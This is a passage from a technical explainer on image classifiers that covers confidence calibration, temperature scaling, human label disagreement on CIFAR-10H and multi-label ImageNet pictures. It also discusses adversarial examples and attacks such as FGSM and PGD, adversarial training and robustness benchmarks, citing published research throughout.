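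The same cancellation can happen inside a bin. Suppose the network has 72% confidence on half the pictures in the middle row and gets 80% of them right, while it has 78% confidence on the other half and gets 60% right. Giving each half its own bin would raise their combined contribution from 1.5 to 3.9. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) stress in *h-calibration* that a low error under one choice of bins doesn't guarantee a low error under another.

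A low ECE also doesn't make a network informative. The output of the network in the first row of the table of cases doesn't depend on the picture. If 73% of the pictures show cats, the network always outputs "cat" with 73% confidence, and its ECE is zero.

### The other probabilities

ECE as defined above leaves out the "dog" probability we started with, because "dog" wasn't the most probable class. Suppose a network gives each of 100 pictures 70% "cat", 20% "dog" and 10% "truck", and the pictures turn out to show 70 cats, 5 dogs and 25 trucks. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it gives "dog" four times the probability it should and "truck" less than half.

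Huang and colleagues distinguish this top-label calibration from two stricter kinds. Classwise calibration requires the probabilities for each class to match that class's frequency, so 20% of all pictures given 20% "dog" must be dogs. Canonical calibration requires all the probabilities to match together, so pictures given 70% "dog", 20% "cat" and 10% "truck" must contain those classes in those proportions. A network can be classwise calibrated without being canonically calibrated. For example, it might give "dog" too high a probability when most of the rest goes to "cat" and too low a probability when most of the rest goes to "truck", so that the two errors cancel.

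Most studies report only top-label calibration because canonical calibration is very hard to measure. With 1,000 classes, hardly any two images get similar lists of probabilities, so there are too few similar predictions to average over. With two classes this problem disappears, since the second probability is one minus the first.

### From overconfidence to underconfidence

Modern interest in calibration goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of LeNet, an old network with five layers, was close to its accuracy. A residual network with 110 layers was more accurate but much too confident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%. In the paper's experiments, calibration got worse with more layers, more units per layer, batch normalisation and a weaker penalty on large weights, though Guo and colleagues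 don't claim that these changes cause the miscalibration.

They do describe a plausible mechanism, which is that margins keep growing after a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly. During part of one training run on CIFAR-100, the network's test error fell from 29% to 27% even though its probabilities got worse, which raised the cross-entropy loss on the same test pictures.

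As a remedy, Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling, which uses the same formula as distillation. After training, one finds the temperature T that minimises the cross-entropy loss on labelled pictures the network hasn't seen, then keeps T fixed. This doesn't change the network's accuracy.

This one number reduced the residual network's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and a 152-layer network's ECE on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. A more flexible method, which recombines all the logits with a full matrix of weights, overfitted and raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5%.

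Temperature scaling can't fix the example with too many dogs and too few trucks, though, because if "dog" has a larger logit than "truck", it also has a larger probability at every temperature.

It would be out of date to assume that networks are always overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared six models on ImageNet. They found the newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, underconfident, and describe the older group, ResNet, the Vision Transformer and the Swin Transformer, as overconfident. (ConvNeXt and ResNet are convolutional; the others are transformers.) They give these figures for two of them:

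| Model | Accuracy | Direction of error | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | Underconfident | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Vision Transformer | 81.8% | Overconfident | 0.038 | 0.021 |

If each model is either overconfident at every level of confidence or underconfident at every level, ConvNeXt's average confidence was about 77% and the Vision Transformer's about 86%. ConvNeXt was then less confident despite being more accurate, and it assigned the wrong classes a much higher total probability than its error rate justified. An underconfident model needs a temperature below 1, which sharpens its probabilities.

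Hekler and colleagues didn't test what causes the underconfidence. They mention architecture, large-scale pretraining, data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes. Label smoothing would make a model less confident, since it keeps margins from growing.

Calibration also depends on where the pictures come from. On ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in the same way as ImageNet's, calibration error rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. Accuracy usually falls faster than confidence when pictures change, which closes part of the gap for an underconfident model, so the newer models' lower error doesn't mean they had become better at estimating their confidence on unfamiliar pictures. A temperature fitted on the original pictures can therefore make calibration worse on changed ones. On heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling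 left EVA with a larger ECE than no correction, by 0.034 at the worst level of corruption.

### Asking fifty people

Checking the ambiguity reading requires knowing how people see each picture. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) had 2,571 participants each sort 200 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures into the ten classes. This produced 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per picture. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, gives the share of people who chose each label for each picture. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so people disagree more often than they would about sharp photographs.

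Peterson and colleagues show pictures on which a network and the participants agree about the most probable class but differ systematically about the others. Such pictures count as fully correct under ordinary accuracy. They also trained networks further on different kinds of labels and measured how well the networks then predicted people's choices on other pictures. For a VGG network, the cross-entropy against the human shares was 0.54 after further training on ordinary labels, 0.42 with the average human shares for each class, and 0.34 with the shares for each picture (lower is better). So the class averages, which capture how much cats in general resemble dogs, for example, account for part of the improvement, and information about the particular picture adds to it.

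The human shares are an imperfect measure of ambiguity. With 51 votes, a true share of 27% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Participants also sometimes click on the wrong label or don't know the answer. When Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled ImageNet, they found an extreme case, a photograph of a sidewinder labelled "Saharan horned viper". Non-experts can hardly tell the two snakes apart, so a vote would have measured what people know about snakes. The team identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

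Two papers from 2026 used CIFAR-10H to test temperature scaling. The usual method fits the temperature to a single label per picture, even when a third of the participants chose a different one. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes the network overconfident. If 70% of people call each picture in a group of similar pictures a cat and 30% call it a dog, the majority label is "cat" for every picture, so the loss keeps falling as the network's confidence in "cat" approaches 100%. If the target is the human shares instead, the loss is lowest at 70%.

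They showed the effect with artificial data in which one of three clusters was ambiguous in this way. Temperature scaling with majority labels reduced the ECE measured against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but increased the ECE measured against the true 70/30 split from 6.26% to 9.64%.

For CIFAR-10H, Tao and colleagues used half the pictures to fit the temperature and the other half to test it. To compute the ECE, they drew one label per picture at random from the human votes and averaged the result over 100 draws. They also report the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the network's probabilities and the human vote shares for each picture, averaged over pictures. The ten-unit classifier's probabilities for its picture score 0.146 if everyone calls it a cat and 0.002 if people split 70/30 between cat and dog.

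| Network | Temperature fitted to | T | ECE against votes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | (no scaling) | 1 | 4.97% | 0.120 |
| ResNet-50 | Majority labels | 2.03 | 4.29% | 0.112 |
| ResNet-50 | Human shares | 3.18 | 1.51% | 0.110 |
| Vision Transformer | (no scaling) | 1 | 4.99% | 0.111 |
| Vision Transformer | Majority labels | 2.04 | 4.48% | 0.106 |
| Vision Transformer | Human shares | 3.07 | 0.85% | 0.102 |

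Both networks were overconfident relative to the human votes, and fitting to majority labels corrected only a small part of this. Fitting to the vote shares instead cut ResNet-50's remaining expected calibration error by about two thirds. Using one randomly chosen vote per picture worked almost as well as using all 51.

The same change of temperature improved ResNet-50's Brier score by only about 2%. Part of the remaining score comes from the 2.7% of pictures that the network misclassifies. A temperature makes the network less confident about all pictures, which can correct its average confidence without identifying the pictures that people found ambiguous. Another result from Tao and colleagues supports this explanation. They fitted a temperature without human votes, by smoothing every label by the same amount, which they estimated from the network's confidence. This method has no information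 about which pictures divided people, yet it gave ResNet-50 an ECE of 1.57%, nearly as good as with the votes.

In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) used the Brier score to measure directly how much worse a network's probabilities are when its temperature is fitted to majority labels. Dogah trained residual networks with 18, 50 and 101 layers on CIFAR-10, three times each. Using half the test pictures, Dogah fitted one temperature to the ordinary labels and another to the shares of people who chose each class. On the other half, the second temperature improved the scores by 0.002, 0.003 and 0.003 respectively, lowering the 50-layer network's score from 0.139 to 0.136. The temperature fitted to people's answers was 1.26 to 1.32 times as high as the one fitted to labels, so the results of both papers indicate that the usual method leaves networks too confident.

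The three differences rise only from 0.002 to 0.003, which is weak evidence for Dogah's interpretation that they grow with the size of the network. People disagree far more often when judging whether one sentence follows from another, and in those language tasks the average difference was 0.079. For small pictures of animals and vehicles, then, the choice of labels affects the average confidence but makes little difference to how well the probabilities fit each picture.

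### Pictures with several right answers

Classifiers trained on ImageNet often give some probability to a class other than the label because that class is also in the image. ImageNet's creators searched the internet for pictures of each class and asked people whether the class was present. A photograph of a desk with a monitor and a mouse could therefore be labelled "desk", "monitor" or "mouse", depending on the search term.

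In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. They used several networks to propose labels, kept the original label when all the networks agreed with it, and had five people judge the proposals for each of the other 24,889 pictures. About 29% of the pictures they relabelled contain several objects or belong to a class that ImageNet lists under two names, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "laptop" and "notebook".

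Later estimates of how many pictures have more than one valid label vary widely. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) puts the share at about 16% for ImageNet, using the labels of Beyer and colleagues, and at about 48% for ImageNetV2. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to mark the objects that stand out in each ImageNet picture, and got 33.3%. They attribute their higher figure for ImageNet to more exhaustive labelling. They also found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong and that 3.8% of the pictures show no ImageNet class, so any class a network assigns probability to is wrong for those pictures, as it is for the kettle.

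The probabilities of lower-ranked classes carry information about an image. Beyer and colleagues found that networks' second and third guesses were valid labels far more often than expected by chance, even though the networks had been trained with one label per picture. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that nearly half of the mistakes that remained on pictures with several labels were valid alternatives.

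But the probabilities are a poor guide to how much of each object is present, as in the picture of a cat and a truck. The network can also learn which of several correct labels the dataset tends to use. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, and picking a valid label at random would match the original label 29.9% of the time. Two of the best networks that Beyer and colleagues tested matched it 71.1% of the time. A high probability for "desktop computer" is therefore partly a prediction of which label the photograph was given.

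Duplicate classes are the extreme case. If two labels both mean sunglasses, and each is given to half of all pictures of sunglasses, a network that assigns 50% to each label is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody doubts what the pictures show.

Calibration is also harder to measure when an image has several valid labels. Counting any valid label as correct raises accuracy but leaves confidence unchanged, so an overconfident network looks better calibrated and an underconfident one looks worse. Volkov and colleagues found that their labels raised the accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2 percentage points. This increase is small compared with ConvNeXt's calibration error of 9.4 points, but not compared with the errors of 1 or 2 points that remain after temperature scaling.

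### When it can be read as uncertainty

We can read "27% dog" as meaning that about 27% of pictures with that score show dogs, if someone has checked the probabilities for "dog" on labelled pictures from the same source. A low expected calibration error for the top class isn't enough, and the check may not hold for a different kind of picture. The extreme case is an adversarial example, a deliberately altered picture that the network can mislabel with high confidence.

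Reading a partial probability as a sign that a particular picture is ambiguous requires a closer match with human judgements than the networks on CIFAR-10H achieved. Choosing the right temperature brought their average confidence close to the rate at which people agree, but did little to show which pictures people disagree about.

A single list of probabilities can't reveal a lack of knowledge, because the network has to divide 100% among its classes even when the image belongs to none of them. Comparing several separately trained networks helps somewhat. They tend to rank the wrong classes similarly on familiar pictures, so strong disagreement suggests that the training pictures didn't provide enough information to classify the image. Agreement is weaker evidence that they did, since networks trained on the same pictures can all lack the same information.

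Without such checks, the number reflects the training method and the temperature as well as the resemblance between classes. The ten-unit classifier's 26.8% has not been checked in this way. It means that the evidence for "cat" exceeds the evidence for "dog" by 1, and we would need many more pictures to find out how often the classifier is wrong at that margin.

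## How small input changes shift class probabilities

In the ten-unit classifier, "cat" stays ahead of "dog" after the loss of any one or two units, provided the others stay the same. If all ten units change at once, each in the direction that favours "dog", a much smaller change in each is enough to put "dog" ahead.

### Coordinated and random changes

Suppose that units 1 to 6, which favour cat over dog, fall from 1 to 0.7, while units 7 to 10, which favour dog, rise from 1 to 1.3. The first six changes reduce cat's margin over dog by 6 · 0.3 · 0.4 = 0.72, and the other four reduce it by 4 · 0.3 · 0.35 = 0.42. The margin drops by 1.14 in total, from 1 to −0.14. Cat's probability falls to 46.1% and dog's rises to 53.0%.

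This change has a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares) of 0.3 · √10 ≈ 0.95. Removing a single unit is a slightly longer change, with a length of 1, but lowers the margin by at most 0.4.

Now change every unit by 0.3 again, but toss a coin for each direction. Most of the effects cancel. Their average is zero, and because the variances of independent changes add up, the standard deviation of the margin's change is

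0.3 · √(6 · 0.4² + 4 · 0.35²) ≈ 0.36

The label changes only if the margin falls by more than 1. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of signs for ten units, only the coordinated one lowers the margin that much. If even one sign is wrong, the margin falls by at most 0.93 and the label stays "cat".

For the general rule, write d_k = w_(s,k) − w_(t,k) for the effect of unit k on the margin between classes s and t, and ε for the size of the change in each unit:

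largest coordinated change = ε Σ_k |d_k|

typical random change = ε √(Σ_k d_k²)

If all n units have weights of the same size d, coordinated changes have an effect of εnd and random changes have an effect of ε√n·d. Coordination therefore multiplies the effect by √n, which is about 3 for ten units, 45 for the 2,048 final units of ResNet-50, and 388 for a photograph made up of 150,528 numbers.

This classifier is fragile because its units' contributions partly cancel, rather than because the evidence is spread across many units. The ten units' contributions to the margin add up to 3.8 if we ignore their signs, but the margin is only 1 after cancellation. Changing each unit by 1/3.8, or about 26%, in the direction that reduces the margin is therefore enough to erase it. If each of the ten units instead added 0.1 to cat's lead, the margin would again be 1 and the evidence would be just as spread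 out, but every unit would have to fall by 100% to erase the margin.

Concentrating the evidence can also make a network easier to attack. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks that are easy to compress because a few units or directions hold most of a layer's weight. For example, if a layer passes on changes along four directions at their original size, putting the same total weight (measured by the sum of squares) into one direction makes the layer double any change along that direction and ignore the other three. An attacker can then get a larger effect from a change of the same size by using that direction. Barsbey and colleagues proved a bound that reflects this effect, and found in experiments that these compressible networks were easier to attack, even after training designed to resist attacks.

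### From units to pixels

An attacker usually controls the pixels, not the units. Each pixel affects many units through many layers, but for a small change r to the image x, all of this reduces to one list of slopes:

margin(x + r) ≈ margin(x) + g · r

Here g is the gradient of the margin. It has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the margin changes as that value rises. The backward pass that computes weight corrections during training can also compute g, with about the same amount of computation.

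The formula is the same as for the final units, with g in place of the weight differences. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, the most damaging change subtracts ε from every value with a positive slope and adds ε to every value with a negative one. The margin then falls by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes.

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that the margin between cat and truck has a slope of size 0.01 with respect to every value in a 224×224 colour photograph. Changing one value by a single brightness level, 1/255, then moves the margin by 0.00004. Changing all 150,528 values by one level, each in the direction that favours truck, moves the margin by 5.9, which is more than cat's lead of 5. If the directions are random, the typical change is 0.015.

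*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) analyzes a two-class linear classifier that decides by the sign of the score w · x. Changing every pixel by 2|w · x| / Σ|w_i|, each in the right direction, negates the score, and half that change is enough to reach the decision boundary. An attack can therefore be small whenever the score is small compared with Σ|w_i|.

In high dimensions, small changes to the input values can typically reverse a linear score if the weights are random. For an image with n values and a weight vector that both have length 1, the score is usually around 1/√n and the absolute weights add up to about 0.8√n. Reversing the score of a photograph with 150,528 values then requires changing each value by about 0.6% of its typical size. Trained weights aren't random, and training should produce larger scores, so the calculation makes small attacks plausible but doesn't prove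 that they exist for a given network.

### The linear account

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that neural networks are vulnerable to small input changes because they are too linear. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, or overfitting. Designers use ReLU and similar functions, which keep a network close to linear, because this makes training easier. If a weight vector has n entries with an average magnitude of m, changing each pixel by ε can shift its output by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

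Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L)

L is the cross-entropy loss for the correct label, and "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1. The attack uses the loss instead of a margin, but the two are closely related. For the ten-unit classifier's cat picture, the gradient p − y gives

∇L = 0.268 · ∇(z_dog − z_cat) + 0.005 · ∇(z_truck − z_cat)

Raising the loss is therefore almost the same as lowering cat's margin over dog.

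On MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, a visible change that leaves the digits readable. A network of maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional version for CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% of its altered images at ε = 0.1. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, changed its label for one photograph at ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

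Attacking a purely linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, so adversarial examples don't require nonlinearity. Training with random noise was a poor defence, as the square-root rule would suggest. Maxout networks trained with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial digits.

The success of a one-step attack doesn't show that deep networks are nearly linear at this scale. A ReLU network is exactly linear only within a region where no unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that a line in the direction of the attack crosses significantly more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation of adversarial examples.

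That conclusion is a little too strong, because counting regions doesn't measure how much the slope changes from one to the next, and many small changes in slope could still leave the margin falling fairly steadily. The result does refute the literal claim that the network behaves as one linear function between the two pictures. It doesn't refute the argument that many small effects add up when their signs agree, which only requires the gradient to remain roughly accurate along the way.

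### Projected gradient descent

When the slopes change along the way, an attacker can recompute them. Projected gradient descent does this by taking several small steps, each with a fresh gradient. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, give the usual update rule:

x^(t+1) = Π( x^(t) + α · sign(∇_x L(x^(t))) )

The step size is α. The projection Π moves any pixel value that has strayed too far back to the nearest allowed value, which must lie within ε of the original and within the valid range for a pixel. (The method climbs the loss, despite its name. Descent refers to the equivalent problem of minimising the negative loss.)

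Huang, Chen and Lin use ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps when they train networks on CIFAR-10. If a pixel value starts at level 100 out of 255 and its slope stays positive, the first four steps raise it to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If the slope then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the value goes back to 106. The fast gradient sign method would have moved it to 108 in one step and left it there.

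### Lower confidence, another label, a chosen label

An attack may only lower the network's confidence, or it may change the label, or it may produce one particular label. These aims can require very different amounts of change. Here is the ten-unit classifier again, with units 1 to 6 lowered and units 7 to 10 raised by the same amount:

| Change in each unit | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
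| 0 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 64.6% | 34.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 46.1% | 53.0% | 0.9% |

A change of 0.1 lowers the confidence in "cat" without changing the label, while a change of 0.3 produces a wrong label. No change, however large, can produce the label "truck", because all of truck's weights are negative, all of cat's are positive, and ReLU prevents any activation from falling below zero. An attacker can raise truck's probability to at most 33.3%, by setting all ten units to zero, which gives every class the same probability.

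An attacker who will accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack) raises the loss for the correct label, while one who wants a specific label (a targeted attack) lowers the loss for that label. In most published robustness figures, any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, so changing the label from "toy poodle" to "miniature poodle" counts as much as changing it to "fish".

### Whether the runner-up is the easiest target

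It seems natural that the class with the second-highest probability should be the easiest one to reach, because it has the smallest margin to overcome. But the distance to a class boundary also depends on how quickly the margin shrinks:

distance to the boundary with class t ≈ (z_s − z_t) / (size of the gradient of z_s − z_t)

The size of the gradient is the sum of its absolute entries if the limit on the input change applies to each pixel separately, and its Euclidean length if the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change.

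We can add a fourth class, "fox", to the ten-unit classifier, with a weight of −0.3 from each of units 1 to 6 and 1.075 from each of units 7 to 10. On the cat picture, the fox logit is 2.5, the third highest of the four.

| | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Cat's margin over the class | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sum of absolute weight differences from cat | 3.8 | 9.3 |
| Change per unit needed to reach the boundary | 0.26 | 0.16 |

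Fox starts further behind cat than dog does, but changing the classifier's answer to fox is easier than changing it to dog. A change of 0.2 in each unit moves fox from third place to first, with 44.3% against 30.9% for cat and 24.3% for dog.

Shared features make it more likely that the margin between the correct class and a similar class is both small and hard to change. In an image of a cat, for example, evidence that counts equally towards cat and dog helps make dog the runner-up, but it cancels out of the margin between them.

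When one rival class has a much higher probability than the others, it will probably still be the nearest. For the handwritten 5, LeNet gave 52% to "5" and 44% to "0", so the margin over "0" was only 0.17 in log-probability. The other eight digits shared 4%, so the margin over each was at least 2.6. For any of them to be nearer than "0", the gradient of its margin would have to be at least 15 times as large as the gradient of the margin over "0".

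The distance formula uses the slopes at the original picture, so it is most reliable for nearby boundaries. For distant boundaries, the attacker has to run a targeted attack on each class and compare the results.

### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues had posed the problem as a search for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. For an image x and a target label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r lying between 0 and 1

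The goal is to find the change r with the smallest Euclidean length ‖r‖₂ such that f(x + r) = l, where f returns the network's label for an input and l is the target label. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so "Intriguing properties of neural networks" uses an approximation that minimises c|r| + loss(x + r, l). The constant c sets the trade-off between a small change and a low loss for the target label. The method searches for a value of c that gives a small change and still produces the target label.

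"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) measures distortion as the root mean square change per pixel value. Over 64 ImageNet pictures altered to fool AlexNet, the distortion averaged 0.0065, or about 1.7 brightness levels out of 255. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in the paper's randomly chosen examples "ostrich". Random noise was much less effective at causing errors. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly, while adversarial changes with an average distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

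Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether the altered images would fool other networks. In one experiment, they split the MNIST training images in half and trained three small fully connected networks. They altered the test digits to fool the first network, then gave them to all three. The table shows the error rates. All three networks had error rates of about 2% on the unaltered digits.

| Network | Distortion of 0.06 | Enlarged to 0.1 | Random noise of 0.1 |
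|---|---|---|---|
| The one attacked | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Different layer sizes, same half of the pictures | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same layer sizes, other half of the pictures | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

At the smallest distortion that fools the first network, few of the examples also fool the network trained on the other half of the data. This is expected, since each example lies only just beyond the first network's decision boundary. Making the same changes about 60% larger raises the second network's error rate to 43%, while random noise of the same size has almost no effect. The direction of the changes therefore transfers much better than their exact size. Why separately trained networks share such directions is part of the debate about overlapping features. The networks in this experiment weren't convolutional, and Szegedy and colleagues had only preliminary evidence from AlexNet that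 convolutional networks behave similarly.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" gives an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers with weights can enlarge a change, measured by its Euclidean length. The limits range from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and their product is almost 800,000. Barsbey and colleagues note that such products are too pessimistic, because multiplying the limits assumes that the most sensitive directions of successive layers line up perfectly and ignores the effect of ReLU. A large product doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough one would rule them out.

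### Adversarial training

The most successful defence is adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples, produced during training, with their correct labels. In the notation of Huang, Chen and Lin, it solves

min_θ Σ_i max_(x′ near x_i) L(f_θ(x′), y_i)

θ is the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the worst allowed version x′ of each training picture. The outer minimum is ordinary training on those versions. Since the weights keep changing, old adversarial examples go out of date and the attack has to run again at every step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite estimates that this makes training take 3 to 30 times as long.

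Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial training practical by using their one-step attack to generate the altered pictures. They weighted the loss on original and altered pictures equally. The maxout network's error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%. They trained and tested the network with the same kind of attack, so the result is weak evidence about how it would handle stronger ones.

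Later researchers mostly trained with projected gradient descent. They ran into robust overfitting, in which a network's resistance to attack on test images worsens while its training loss keeps falling. Huang, Chen and Lin say the most effective remedy so far is arguably to train on large numbers of synthetic images. For one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, they list a robust accuracy of 63.96% with 1 million synthetic images and 67.31% with 20 million and longer training.

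### How robust the best classifiers are

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. RobustBench's main limit on the change to each pixel value is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry was a convolutional network from 2024, trained with 300 million synthetic images. For ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for several adversarially trained networks on a sample of 1,000 images. Wang and colleagues report a higher figure, on 5,000 images, for a vision transformer with a billion parameters, trained on more than a billion images.

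| Dataset and limit | Network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench |
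| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | Reznik and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | Reznik and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g (transformer) | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

Adversarial training raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to almost 74%. But an attack still changes the best network's answer from right to wrong on about 20% of the test pictures, even though the dataset has only ten classes.

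Accuracy under attack depends heavily on the size of the change. A transformer that Huang, Chen and Lin trained on CIFAR-10 reached 95.13% accuracy without an attack, 91.74% with changes of up to 2/255 and 72.03% with changes of up to 8/255. On ImageNet, the accuracy of their convolutional network ConvNeXt-B fell from 76.30% without an attack to 67.48% at 2/255 and 56.42% at 4/255. It fell to 47.64% when the attack was instead limited by the Euclidean length of the whole change.

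Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 30 ImageNet networks on RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture. The robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. Bunzel also notes that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind current research.

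Attacking a network gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, since a better attack may succeed where AutoAttack failed. MeanSparse, a method that modifies an already trained network, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, but an attack adapted to the method reduced this to 73.10%. For another defence, a stronger attack reduced robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. Some networks have a mathematically provable robust accuracy instead, but a small convolutional network on the same leaderboard with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

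Resisting small changes doesn't give a network human-like categories either. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two robust networks to choose different classes, and asked 60 people to choose between those two classes. Each of the four networks involved agreed with people about half the time, but their average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two networks agreed with each choice a person made. A fairer test used 17 robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time on average, while the participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

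## What an attack changes inside the network

An attack alters only the pixels, so it has to change the label through the units between the pixels and the output. Researchers have recorded these units on the same picture before and after an attack. In a few experiments, they also swapped units or switched them off to test whether the recorded changes affect the label.

### A ski resort that becomes a bedroom

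Bau and colleagues took a photograph that their VGG-16 network correctly classified as a ski resort and altered it so that the network classified it as a bedroom. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that produces a chosen label. The altered photograph looked the same as the original.

They then compared the four units that their removal experiments had ranked as most important to each class. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less to the altered photograph. The units for beds, heads and sofas responded more, in places where the photograph showed none of these things.

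In attacks on 1,000 images with various target classes, the units whose peak activation changed most were, on average, those most important to the original class and the target class. A unit's peak activation is the highest value anywhere in its feature map.

These measurements show that the attack changed both the units and the label, but not that the first change caused the second. The removal experiments make a causal link plausible for the ski-resort units, because the network recognises few ski resorts without those units. They are weaker evidence for the bedroom units, because a network may need its bed unit to recognise bedrooms even if raising that unit can't make it classify a ski slope as a bedroom. A direct test would be to return all eight units to their original values in the altered photograph and check whether the network predicts "ski resort" again.

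We should expect roughly this pattern from any efficient attack. An attacker who could set the units directly, with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change, would do best to change each unit in proportion to its effect on the margin. In the experiment, controlling only the pixels was enough to get close to this.

*Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ranks the units of the last convolutional layer by how much an attack changes each unit's contribution to the logits (its activation times its weight). In one example, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 gives "cat" a probability of about 1 before the attack and "dog" a probability of about 1 after it. One unit picks out the cat's face in the original picture but not in the altered one.

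### Suppression and promotion

An attack can lower the logit of the true class, raise the logit of the target class, or do both. In the ten-unit classifier, moving every unit by 0.3 lowered cat's logit from 4 to 3.04 and raised dog's from 3 to 3.18, so most of the lost margin came from the drop in cat's logit.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured this split separately for each part of a picture. They divided altered ImageNet pictures into squares of 13×13 pixels, restored the original pixels in one square at a time, and recorded how the two logits changed:

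suppression = true-class logit with the square restored − true-class logit under the full attack

promotion = target-class logit under the full attack − target-class logit with the square restored

r = log₂(promotion / suppression)

If either quantity is negative, a small positive number replaces it so that the logarithm is defined. The change in a square counts as mainly promoting if r is above 1, meaning promotion is more than twice as large as suppression. It counts as mainly suppressing if r is below −1, and as balanced in between.

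The same calculation works for groups of units in the ten-unit classifier:

| Units restored | Suppression of cat | Promotion of dog | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 1.08 | −0.36 | Mainly suppressing |
| 7 to 10 | −0.12 | 0.54 | Mainly promoting |

Restoring a square is an intervention, so it measures a causal effect on the logits when the rest of the attack stays in place.

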